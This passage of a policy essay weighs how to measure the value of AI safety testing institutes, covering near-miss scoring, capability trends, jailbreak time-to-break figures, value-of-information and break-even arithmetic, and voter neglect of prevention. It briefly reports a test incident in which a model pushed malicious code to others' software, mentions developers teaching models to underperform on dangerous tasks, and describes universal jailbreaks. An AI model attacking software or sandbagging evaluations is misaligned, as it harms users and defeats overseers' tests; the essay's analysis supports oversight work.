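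The accuracy of the scores depends on the risk model behind them. If the model leaves out a route to disaster, an event on that route may get a low score or none. The count also depends on honest reporting. American nuclear plants must by law report such events, but AI companies have no comparable duty to AISI. Where reporting is voluntary, a company can improve its figures by reporting less, so a fall in reported near misses may reflect worse reporting rather than greater safety.

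AISI's July test incident would be a natural candidate for this kind of scoring. An analyst would need the probabilities that another maintainer would have accepted the malicious code from Mythos 5, that users would then have installed it before anyone noticed, and that it would then have done damage. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities. Analysts can still record which barriers failed and which held, and a series of incidents in which fewer and fewer barriers held would be alarming even without exact probabilities.

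### Whether small events predict large ones

Near-miss counting rests on an assumption about how small and large accidents are related. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that safety managers still draw as a triangle. He wrote that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Many managers took this to mean that reducing the small accidents at the base would reduce the deaths at the top in proportion.

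Critics object that nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original records are lost. They also object that many fatal accidents have different causes from minor ones. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people after a tower overfilled with flammable liquid. An independent panel later found that the company had relied too much on its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. Preventing falls and cut hands had done little to prevent the overfilling. Heinrich's defenders can reply that his idea concerned accidents of the same kind, so a manager should compare large leaks with small leaks rather than with falls.

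Both sides can find some support in the nuclear record. Sornette and colleagues analysed 99 events between 1952 and 2009 that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the rate of such events fell by roughly 70%, but the researchers detected no change in the proportion that became very costly. If that proportion really stayed the same, large accidents also became about 70% rarer, which is broadly what the triangle implies. However, a few very large accidents are poor evidence that the proportion stayed the same. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) also reports a different pattern after Three Mile Island, when moderate losses were suppressed but the largest became relatively more prominent.

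The proportions matter because the largest events cause most of the damage. In the data that Sornette and colleagues used, the probability that a loss reaches size S is proportional to 1/S^0.7. Losses at least ten times as large are therefore about one-fifth as common, so each tenfold step up in size adds more to the total damage than the step below it. With an exponent below 1, the average loss never settles at a stable value as the record grows, because a new disaster can always exceed all earlier losses combined. An agency that eliminated nearly all small events and none of the largest would have an excellent record but prevent little of the harm.

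A small AI incident is informative about a large one if both have the same mechanism. An agent that attacks a stranger's software during a test has done on a small scale what people fear on a large one. When a teenager tricks a chatbot into swearing, we learn much less about whether its safeguards would stop somebody making a weapon. Combining the two in one count of AI incidents would repeat the mistake at Texas City.

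### Official rules for measuring prevention

Budget officials faced this problem long before AI. In 2002 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, introduced a questionnaire for judging whether programmes worked. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Bush Administration's Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART)*, it was meant to influence decisions about funding and management. OMB (2002) told agencies to choose measures that reflected their mission, "not merely ones for which there are data". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted that OMB had rated almost half of the programmes "results not demonstrated".

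OMB's *Performance Measurement Challenges and Strategies* (2003) accepts that measuring deterrence and prevention means considering what would happen without the programme. Its example is the Coast Guard's work against drug smuggling. If smugglers send far more drugs and the Coast Guard seizes somewhat more, seizures make the programme look successful even though more drugs get through. The total volume of drugs entering the country is closer to the real aim, but the Coast Guard only partly controls it. OMB advises agencies to choose a measure between these extremes that reflects the aim closely enough to matter and that the programme can still affect.

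OMB warns against making the absence of disaster the only goal of programmes where a single failure would be catastrophic, such as those meant to prevent nuclear accidents or terrorism. With that as its only goal, an agency could claim success regardless of how much it had spent or how many close calls there had been. OMB recommends using several proxy measures, each with a demonstrated link to the final outcome, for instance through a model. It gives the example of the NRC, whose yearly goals included no more than one precursor event and no statistically significant worsening in the industry's safety trends, because there had been no reactor accidents since at least 1999.

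This is sensible advice, but the link is hard to demonstrate. AISI's indicators have no risk model behind them, unlike the precursor count, which has an imperfect one. DSIT's indicator for AISI's work is adults' exposure to harmful material online. It fails OMB's other requirement, that the programme can affect the measure.

Even measures that OMB admired can leave out failures. OMB's *Performance Measure Examples* praises the Agriculture Department for tracking the percentage of known pest introductions that it detects early, but that percentage excludes infestations that nobody has found. The percentage of known AI flaws that developers have repaired would likewise exclude undiscovered flaws, and a testing body could raise it by searching less thoroughly.

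Later rules put less weight on a single rating and more on evaluation. The Evidence Act, an American law of 2018, requires large agencies to publish their main unanswered questions and a plan for studying them. The Magenta Book, the British Treasury's evaluation guide, recommends methods such as contribution analysis. These methods would help AISI explain its role honestly, but they do not provide the missing rate of disasters.

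### Trends in what models can do

The AI Security Institute's published indicators track either what models can do or how well safeguards hold. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. It also reported that the best models' success rate on simplified tests of self-replication had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

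By February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Two newer models then beat even the faster trend. They solved almost all the longest tasks in the suite, of which only six would take an expert eight hours or more, so the test could no longer measure the models properly.

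These figures are good evidence that the danger is changing fast, but they are not evidence of prevention, and AISI does not present them that way. The institute does not try to make models less capable, so the curve would rise whether its work succeeded or failed. Capability figures could help show prevention only if they predicted how much harm to expect without testing. If a well-tested relationship between capability and harm implied 40 serious AI-assisted attacks in a year and only 25 occurred, someone could reasonably argue that defences had stopped some of them, though not that AISI deserved the credit. No such relationship exists yet. AISI's simulated networks have mostly lacked active defenders, and the Trends Report says it should not be treated as a forecast.

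One of its experiments comes closer to measuring harm because it tested what people could do with a model. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet, although writing a protocol is still far from carrying out an attack.

Testers can also change a capability trend, even without intending to deceive anyone, because scores depend on how much computing power a test allows. An institute that wanted a frightening graph could allow each new model more than the last. AISI avoids this in its hacking trend by holding the limit at 2.5 million tokens per task, though this understates what the newest models can do. Developers could also distort the trend by training models on similar tasks to look impressive, or by teaching them to do badly on dangerous tasks.

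### Time to defeat a safeguard

The Trends Report's figures on safeguards come closer to measuring AISI's effect, since strengthening safeguards is part of its job. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but some took far more work to find than others. In tests of two models released six months apart, an expert took 10 minutes to get one to answer dangerous biological questions and more than 7 hours to get the other to do so. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the longer one required a new method. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* cited the longer times as a sign that "huge strides" were under way.

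Two models are weak evidence of a trend. AISI did not name them, so readers cannot tell how much of the fortyfold difference came from six months of progress rather than from other differences between the systems. The same report describes recent models that were still vulnerable to simple, widely available jailbreaks, and much weaker defences outside biology. Across a larger set of models, general ability was almost unrelated to resistance to attack. AISI attributes the improvement mainly to companies' own effort, including extra monitoring and faster repairs. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that AISI's findings strengthen safeguards in real systems. This is plausible, but the times do not show how much of the gain came from AISI.

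Longer times to find a jailbreak are evidence of prevention only if they predict that fewer people will succeed in doing harm. Needing seven hours of expert work might stop an impulsive amateur, and it gives the company more time to notice the attempts and close the account, but it would hardly delay a group that had planned for months. Once one expert has found a jailbreak, others may also be able to copy it in minutes.

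Attackers who switch models may choose an open-weight one, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. In a later analysis, AISI found that the best open-weight model for hacking, released in June 2026, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If an attacker is willing to wait for an equally capable open model, even a perfect safeguard on today's closed models would delay the attack by roughly 4 to 7 months. That delay is useful if defenders repair their systems in the meantime, so a sensible indicator would also track how many repairs they make.

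Researchers could test whether stronger safeguards reduce misuse, and they wouldn't need to wait for a disaster to do it. Safeguards differ greatly between models, and attempts at misuse are far more common than catastrophes. If developers shared comparable counts of misuse, AISI could check whether models whose safeguards took longer to break had less successful misuse per million users. It would have to account for other reasons criminals may prefer certain models, and for the fact that companies with better monitoring catch more misuse and so appear to have more of it.

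The measure is easy to game. A company could tune its defences to the attacks AISI usually tries, or block so many biology questions that honest researchers stop using the model. AISI could lengthen the times by assigning less experienced testers or by reporting only on biological misuse, where defences are strongest. Even if nobody games the measure, the times will fall as testers learn. An attack that took seven hours last year may take two today against the same safeguard. AISI could remove much of this effect by having the same people attack old and new models in random order, provided it chose the models and types of request in advance and published all the results.

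## Estimating what a test is worth

Engineers decide whether to build a flood wall by estimating how likely a flood is and how much damage it would do with and without the wall. They then compare the difference in expected damage with the cost of building. A finance ministry could judge AISI's budget the same way, without waiting the 900 years it would take to observe enough disasters.

The expected loss from a harm is its probability multiplied by its cost. A harm that would cost £10 billion and has a 2% chance of happening this year has an expected loss of £200 million. The actual loss will be either nothing or £10 billion, but a government that faces many unrelated risks of this size can use the expected loss as an average. The average is a poor guide to a loss so large that the country could not recover.

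### The value of a statistical life

Damage can include deaths, so analysts need a price for small changes in the risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation also gives a figure of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million in 2012. American agencies mainly infer the value from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs, while European ones tend to rely on surveys, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*.

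Britain's equivalent is the value of a prevented fatality. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's guide to appraising its own spending, explains that this is the value of a small change in risk, not of a life, and that leaving it out would treat safety as worth nothing. Other agencies price related harms. The American nuclear regulator, for example, prices radiation dose.

The figure is less reliable for large risks. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of death would not necessarily pay $142,000 to avoid a 1% chance, and most people could not afford to. Estimates of what society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe have to extrapolate from small risks to large ones in a similar way.

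### The value of information

A flood wall holds back water, but a test does not make a model any safer. It helps somebody choose better between releasing the model and holding it back. A simple formula gives the size of that improvement, the value of information:

value of a test = lowest expected cost without the test − average lowest expected cost with it.

"Lowest" means that the decision-maker picks the cheapest option given what they know. The average covers every result the test might give, weighted by how likely it is.

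In an example with invented numbers, a new model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model costs £10 billion, and withholding or fixing any model costs £500 million. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected cost of £200 million, which is less than the cost of withholding it, so releasing it is the better choice.

With a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, the company releases the model if it passes and withholds it if it fails.

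| What happens | Probability | Cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous and the test catches it | 1.6% | £500 million | £8 million |
| The model is dangerous and the test misses it | 0.4% | £10 billion | £40 million |
| The model is safe but the test flags it | 4.9% | £500 million | £24.5 million |
| The model is safe and passes | 93.1% | nothing | nothing |

The test reduces the expected cost from £200 million to £72.5 million, so it is worth £127.5 million minus the cost of running it. With a perfect test, the company would withhold only dangerous models, so the test would be worth £190 million, which is the maximum value of testing this model.

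Out of 1,000 such models, the test would flag 65, of which only 16 would be dangerous. Withholding a flagged model is still the right choice, because a 25% chance of losing £10 billion is far worse than a certain loss of £500 million. But a testing body that gave this advice would appear to be wrong three times out of four.

### When a test is worth nothing

Suppose instead that the chance of danger is 0.2%. Out of 10,000 models, 20 are dangerous. The test catches 16 of them but also flags 499 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 3.1% chance of being dangerous, so releasing it has an expected cost of about £311 million, which is less than the £500 million cost of withholding it. The company should release the model whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. If the company withheld flagged models anyway, its expected cost would rise from £20 million to almost £30 million.

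Withholding makes sense only if the chance of danger is above 5%, because £500 million is 5% of £10 billion. A test has value if its result can move the estimate across that threshold. With these error rates, this is possible when the initial estimate is between about 0.33% and 20%. Above 20%, even a model that passes is too dangerous to release. The test is worth most, about £356 million, when the initial estimate is exactly 5%, because releasing and withholding then have equal expected costs.

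More accurate tests are worth running on a wider range of models. If the testers could cut false alarms from 5% to 1%, the test would again be worth running on a model with a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, though its value would be only about £10 million. An institute that thinks catastrophes are very unlikely should therefore care a great deal about reducing false alarms.

A test is also worth nothing if nobody will act on it. A company has a reason to ignore a warning, because it pays the whole cost of withholding a model but only part of the cost of a disaster. If it expected to bear a tenth of the £10 billion, releasing a flagged model would cost it £246 million on average, less than withholding it would, so it would go ahead. In the original example, the company would withhold a flagged model only if it expected to bear at least a fifth of the damage.

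The developer's own tests matter even more. Suppose the company already runs a test as good as the government's, and the two make their mistakes independently. The company's test lowers the expected cost to £72.5 million. Adding the government's test, and withholding any model that either test flags, lowers it only to about £65.4 million. The government's test would be worth £127.5 million on its own, but as a second test it adds only about £7 million, and less if the two teams tend to miss the same flaws. It catches most of the dangerous models the first test missed, but it also doubles the number of false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the second test would be worth about £26 million.

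### Break-even analysis

All these results depend on the chance that a model is dangerous, which nobody knows. Break-even analysis avoids having to state it at the start. The analyst divides the cost of the programme by the cost of the harm to find how far the programme must reduce the probability. For a testing body with a yearly budget of £80 million and a harm of £10 billion,

£80 million ÷ £10 billion = 0.008,

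so the body pays for itself if it cuts the yearly probability by 0.8 percentage points.

Whether that is plausible depends on the size of the original risk. If the yearly probability is 2%, the body must remove 40% of the risk to break even. If it is 0.5%, the body could remove all of it and still not cover its budget from that harm alone. An institute that prevented only 6% of the danger, like the one in the earlier invented chain of probabilities, would break even at a yearly risk of about 13%, or 1.3% if the harm were £100 billion.

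For more than 20 years, Circular A-4, OMB's guidance on analysing regulations, has told US agencies to carry out a break-even analysis when benefits they cannot quantify are likely to be important. The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023, but the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 version, and the Center for Progressive Reform confirms that it did. The 2003 version uses discount rates of 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 version used 2%. At 7%, preventing a dollar of harm ten years from now counts as about 51 cents today, compared with 82 cents at 2%. CAISI writes no regulations, so the circular does not bind it.

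The Treasury's Green Book covers spending and applies directly to AISI. The Treasury considers effects on national security generally impossible to put in money terms. It suggests that officials calculate a switching value, which is how much such a benefit would have to be worth to justify the proposal's cost, and then explain whether that value is likely "based on past evidence". AISI could easily calculate this value, but it has no past AI catastrophes to use as evidence.

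Other parts of the guidance suit AISI better. Officials must not reject a proposal merely because its measured benefits are lower than its costs, though they should examine such proposals rigorously. They usually judge defence spending by cost-effectiveness, comparing the cost of different ways to reach the same goal. They could compare AISI with private testers in the same way, for example by what each spends to find a serious flaw that the developer missed. The Treasury also warns that an ordinary range around a central estimate often misses rare, extreme outcomes such as pandemics.

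Break-even analysis is most useful where officials would otherwise leave a benefit out. The US Environmental Protection Agency declined to put a dollar value on the health benefits of one of its rules because the estimates were uncertain, according to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. Readers who compare only the dollar figures will count those benefits as zero. A break-even figure would at least have shown how large the benefits needed to be.

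### The economic case for spending much more

Economists have mostly studied how much to spend on AI safety overall or how fast to develop AI, and less often the value of one more evaluation. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), for example, cites papers from autumn 2026 on development deadlines and on verifying agreements to restrain AI. The broader estimates still matter for testing bodies because they imply that current budgets are tiny compared with the risk.

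Shulman and Thornley start from published guesses of the risk over the next century: 10% for an AI disaster, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for the next decade. They count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They propose measures against all three dangers, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

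A reduction of that size would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation was using, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Discounting this at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. With less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so these results do not depend on valuing future generations.

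Most of the money in their plan is for biology. At most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, so we can learn little from the total about AI spending alone. But on their cautious assumptions, $10 billion would break even if it cut the decade's risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looks at AI alone. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. At that point,

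spending on safety ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. He sets the risk at 1%. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01 × 1% × 180 gives a rough suggestion of spending 1.8% of GDP.

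Jones's full model gives a much higher figure. Its main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations.

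One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion, or 28,000 times CAISI's yearly allocation. No testing body could usefully spend that much. Jones's figure covers everything that might reduce the risk, including research on building safer models, and nobody has measured how effective any of it is.

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a still larger number. Even with the lowest risk estimates among AI experts, the model's ideal planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, for ever, to avoid the risk. But that figure assumes the risk is removed completely. A real programme would remove only part of it, so the 10% is better read as a ceiling on what safety is worth than as a budget.

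The most extreme result comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He asked how much people should give up now to have a little more in a future that warming might have ruined. The answer depends on how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as the disaster gets worse. Weitzman argued that with so little data, scientists should assume a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes remain fairly likely. He crudely estimated that doubling greenhouse gases had about a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

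Suppose that each time people become ten times poorer, an extra pound becomes worth 100 times as much to them, as in Jones's model. Suppose also that the chance of becoming ten times poorer is 1%, 100 times poorer 0.1%, and 1,000 times poorer 0.01%. Multiplying each chance by the value of an extra pound gives 1, then 10, then 100. Each further step is a tenth as likely but adds ten times as much, so the total grows without limit. Weitzman called his version of this result the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, an analyst must assume a limit to how bad things can get, and the answer then depends largely on that limit.

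### Guessed probabilities

The obvious objection is that the budgets these models recommend depend on a guess about the risk, and experts' estimates of it differ by far more than a factor of ten. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1%, the first dollar spent on safety brings benefits worth about three dollars, and the best budget is 15.8% of GDP. If the risk is 0.1%, the first dollar brings about 30 cents, and the best budget is zero.

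Surveys do not settle how large the existential risk from AI is. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that in an earlier survey of AI researchers, small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on the answers.

They defend their guess by asking readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds that differ only in the things we are unsure about. They claim the proposed measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000, a reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. This makes the claim clearer but adds no evidence for it. A better reply is that the estimate does not have to be accurate as long as the true figure is above the break-even point. For their whole plan that point is about 0.06 percentage points, so even on their most cautious assumptions the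 true figure could be a third lower than their guess and the plan would still be worth its cost.

Their case for pandemic spending is much stronger because it draws on past pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. AI has no such record yet. The nearest substitute would be data on smaller harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, so a break-even calculation for AISI based on Britain's yearly cyber losses is easier to defend than one based on extinction.

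Governments already use guesses of this kind. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* includes 1.0% for catastrophic risk in the rate that officials use to discount future benefits. The Treasury has to assume some figure. It would be odd to accept a guess about catastrophe when discounting a programme's benefits but reject every guess about whether a programme could make a catastrophe less likely.

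The same arithmetic can count against spending. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart used it to assess American counterterrorism in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). By then the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They assumed that this extra money reduced the risk by 45 percentage points, and put the damage from a successful attack like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010 at about $100 million. On those figures, the extra spending would break even only if there would otherwise have been 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day.

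A break-even rate of four attacks a day is implausibly high, even without a precise estimate of the terrorist threat. For an attack that cost $200 billion, roughly the scale of 11 September, the rate is one every 14 months, which is still high but easier for a supporter of the spending to defend. Here too the result depends mostly on the harm chosen, so an honest analysis of AISI would give the break-even point for several sizes of harm.

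In an earlier study, Stewart and Mueller compared two ways to stop hijackings. Strengthening cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, while putting armed air marshals on flights cost about $180 million. With strong doors and passengers ready to fight back, there were few hijackings left for marshals to prevent. A budget office could compare government and company AI tests in the same way. Such a comparison is less sensitive to guesses than an estimate of the total risk. If the terrorist threat were twice as large, the cost per life saved would halve for both measures, but it would still be much lower for the doors.

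### Losses large enough to justify anything

A second worry is that a large enough catastrophe can justify any programme. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, made this criticism of Weitzman. If ruin is infinitely bad, people should give up almost everything to avoid the slightest chance of it, which nobody does. Weitzman thought his result should make economists less confident in ordinary cost-benefit analyses that leave out the extremes. He did not recommend unlimited spending.

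Shulman and Thornley limit the size of the loss by counting only what present citizens would pay to protect themselves. They reject arguments based on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people today, which voters would not accept. The limit is still very high. At $7 million a life, a one in a million reduction in the chance that every American dies is worth about $2.3 billion. CAISI's $10 million a year would break even if it reduced that chance by about one in 230 million.

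No one can tell whether a programme reduces the risk by one in 230 million, the amount that would justify its budget, or even whether it reduces or increases the risk. Testing can cause harm, as AISI's July incident showed, and a clean result could make a company careless. By the same reasoning, an increase of one in 230 million would be enough to condemn the programme. To use this kind of argument, a testing body needs some evidence that its work reduces the risk by much more than the break-even amount, such as a list of serious flaws that the developer had missed and then fixed.

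Almost any small agency could pass a test this easy by describing a catastrophe it might prevent. A budget office with limited money therefore also has to rank programmes by how much each would reduce the risk per pound, using the same assumptions for all of them.

### The cost of delay

Withholding a useful model also harms the people who would have benefited from it. The worked example includes this harm in the £500 million cost of withholding. If that cost rose to £2 billion, the value of the test would fall from £127.5 million to £30 million, and above about £2.5 billion the test would be worth nothing. A test that delayed every release, including the safe ones, would add a further cost, and if that cost exceeded £127.5 million per model, it would be better not to test.

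In a separate 2024 paper, Jones considered an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises the result: very fast growth is worth the risk only if extra wealth stays almost as valuable to people as they get richer, or if they expect AI to make their lives much longer. The second condition matters most for the argument about delay. Growth mostly gives people more of what they already have, but if a policy postpones a cure for cancer, more people die. Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

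Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that faster development could be safer. They argue that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to be in danger but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on protection. If so, faster growth would shorten the dangerous period. The argument works only if the danger does pass and faster growth does not add more risk than it removes.

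These are good reasons not to delay every model, but weaker reasons not to test. Without a test, a government worried about dangerous models could only hold back every model, at £500 million each. With the test in the example, a company withholds about one model in 15, and the expected cost per model, including disasters the test fails to prevent, is £72.5 million. As the cost of delay rises, it becomes more valuable to know which models can safely go ahead, until delay costs so much that even a flagged model is worth releasing.

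## Whether voters and politicians underpay for prevention

A break-even calculation can show that prevention is worth its cost, but politicians decide whether to pay for it. Many political scientists have argued that voters reward leaders for rescuing people from disasters and ignore the work of preventing them. If so, ministers have little reason to fund a body like AISI, even when the calculation favours it. There is fairly strong evidence that voters behave this way, although the evidence about what they want suggests that they do want prevention.

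### Votes for relief and for preparedness

Much of the argument goes back to one study of American elections, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). The study matched federal spending and disaster damage to the vote in each county at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief meant money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness meant work done beforehand, such as flood control and emergency planning. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

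Comparing counties directly would mislead, because places that often flood may also vote differently from the rest. Healy and Malhotra used a regression, a statistical method for separating several influences, and gave each county and each election its own constant:

vote share of the president's party = county constant + election constant + effects of damage, relief, preparedness and the party's previous vote share.

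The county constant accounts for permanent differences between counties, such as their rivers or party loyalties, and the election constant accounts for national influences, such as the state of the economy. The estimate therefore measures whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual, compared with how other counties shifted at the same election.

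Increasing relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person raised the president's party's share of the vote there by about 0.77 percentage points, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero, and even the top of the 95% confidence range was less than a sixth of the effect of relief, so a shortage of data does not explain the difference.

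They also estimated the value of preparedness by relating the damage in each county to preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. An extra 1% of that spending, about $6.7 million, reduced damage by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences last longer than one presidential term, and including later savings roughly doubles the figure to $15, assuming 4% interest and 6% yearly wear.

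The $15 estimate is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range from about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, presumably the most urgent ones, so Healy and Malhotra accept that an additional dollar would probably have saved less.

They could test some of the possible reasons for the voters' indifference. Voters did not reward projects that began and finished within one presidential term, so the risk of a later president getting the credit does not fully explain it. Larger projects did not win more votes. Relief spending won votes only when it went to individuals, so clearing debris for a whole town won none. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would have rewarded it.

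Presidents influence where relief goes, which weakens the study. Counties that had backed the president's party at the last election received more relief. Healy and Malhotra controlled for that earlier vote, but if officials also favoured places that were already swinging towards the party, the results exaggerate how many votes relief wins. Critics also object that the study measured votes, not opinions. Voters who have never heard of a new levee cannot reward anyone for it, even if they would gladly have paid for it.

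Such results also do not prove that voters are irrational. Although a president does not cause a hurricane, the storm reveals whether the levees were sound, which nobody could see in dry weather. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues more generally that voters may be reacting to what a disaster has taught them about their leaders, rather than out of misplaced anger.

Voters may reward preparation more when they can see it. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities up to $1 million each for Project Impact, which involved local businesses and community leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to them in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled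 the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme had reportedly helped to limit the damage from that earthquake.

### An official whose preparations nobody sees

A country can end up unprepared even if its voters are sensible. In *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, Fox and Van Weelden built a mathematical model of a policymaker who wants to keep their job and a public that decides whether they do. The policymaker can work on preventing a possible crisis or on things that benefit the public if no crisis comes. The public can't see this choice or the policymaker's ability, so it judges ability only from how things turn out.

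Suppose a crisis has a 2% chance of happening during an official's term (all numbers here are invented). If the official concentrates on everyday services, the public will keep them on 70% of the time without a crisis and 10% of the time with one. If the official works on prevention, services are slightly worse, and the public will keep them on 65% of the time without a crisis and 60% with one. Overall, the official has a 68.8% chance of keeping the job by concentrating on everyday services and a 64.9% chance by working on prevention, so an official who cares only about keeping the job will neglect prevention.

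The public would prefer the opposite. If prevention saves £9 billion in a crisis, it is worth £180 million on average, which could easily exceed the value of slightly better services. Yet the official will prepare only if the chance of a crisis is above about 9%. Making the crisis ten times worse makes prevention ten times more valuable to the public, but it hardly changes the official's calculation, because the most the official can lose is still their job. So officials in the model neglect a crisis that is rare enough, even a catastrophic one.

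In the full model, an official's chances of keeping the job depend on what the public infers about the official's ability. This can further weaken the incentive to prevent disasters, because if the public expects every official to neglect prevention, a disaster reveals little about whether this one is less able than the rest.

### A voter who suspects the spender

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, show why letting the public see the preparations might not solve the problem. In their model, voters react to what a politician spends on prevention but do not know the politician's motives. Some politicians want to protect the public, while others gain from the spending itself, perhaps by steering contracts to friends.

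Suppose 20 politicians in 100 are self-serving and the other 80 are honest. Left to themselves, 90% of the self-serving politicians and 30% of the honest ones would launch a large prevention programme, which is 18 and 24 politicians respectively. If a voter sees a large programme, the chance that a self-serving politician launched it is therefore 18 in 42, or 43%. An untried challenger has only a 20% chance of being self-serving, so the voter has good reason to prefer the challenger, even if the programme is useful.

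Politicians can foresee this, so both the honest and the self-serving spend less to avoid looking corrupt. Voters then cannot infer anyone's motives from low spending and have no reason to replace the people in office. They re-elect nearly all incumbents, even though they know they are getting less protection than they need.

Some experimental evidence supports this kind of suspicion. In *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), the political scientist Talbot Andrews and colleagues ran a game in which players acting as citizens could contribute money to prevent a simulated disaster. A leader knew the true cost of prevention and could exaggerate it. When the rules let the leader profit from excess contributions, citizens trusted the leader less and contributed less.

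Politicians can make worse decisions when voters are more discerning. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) describes an incumbent who knows more than the public about how likely a disaster is. A competent incumbent uses that knowledge if voters judge her only by what happens, but ignores it if they also treat her decision as a sign of her competence, because she then has to consider how the decision looks.

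### What people say when asked

Surveys give a much more favourable picture of voters. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. By contrast, the federal government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010.

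A third of the respondents first read that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, they allocated about $50 million to preparation, compared with $44 million among those who read nothing about either policy. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference to people's answers.

Bechtel and Mannino also asked about a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million. Each respondent saw one of three prices. Average support was 63 out of 100 when the dam cost $14 million and 68 when it cost $2 million. Price affected support, but a sevenfold difference changed it by less than five points. Answers like these show that people approve of prevention, but they are a poor guide to how much a government should spend on it.

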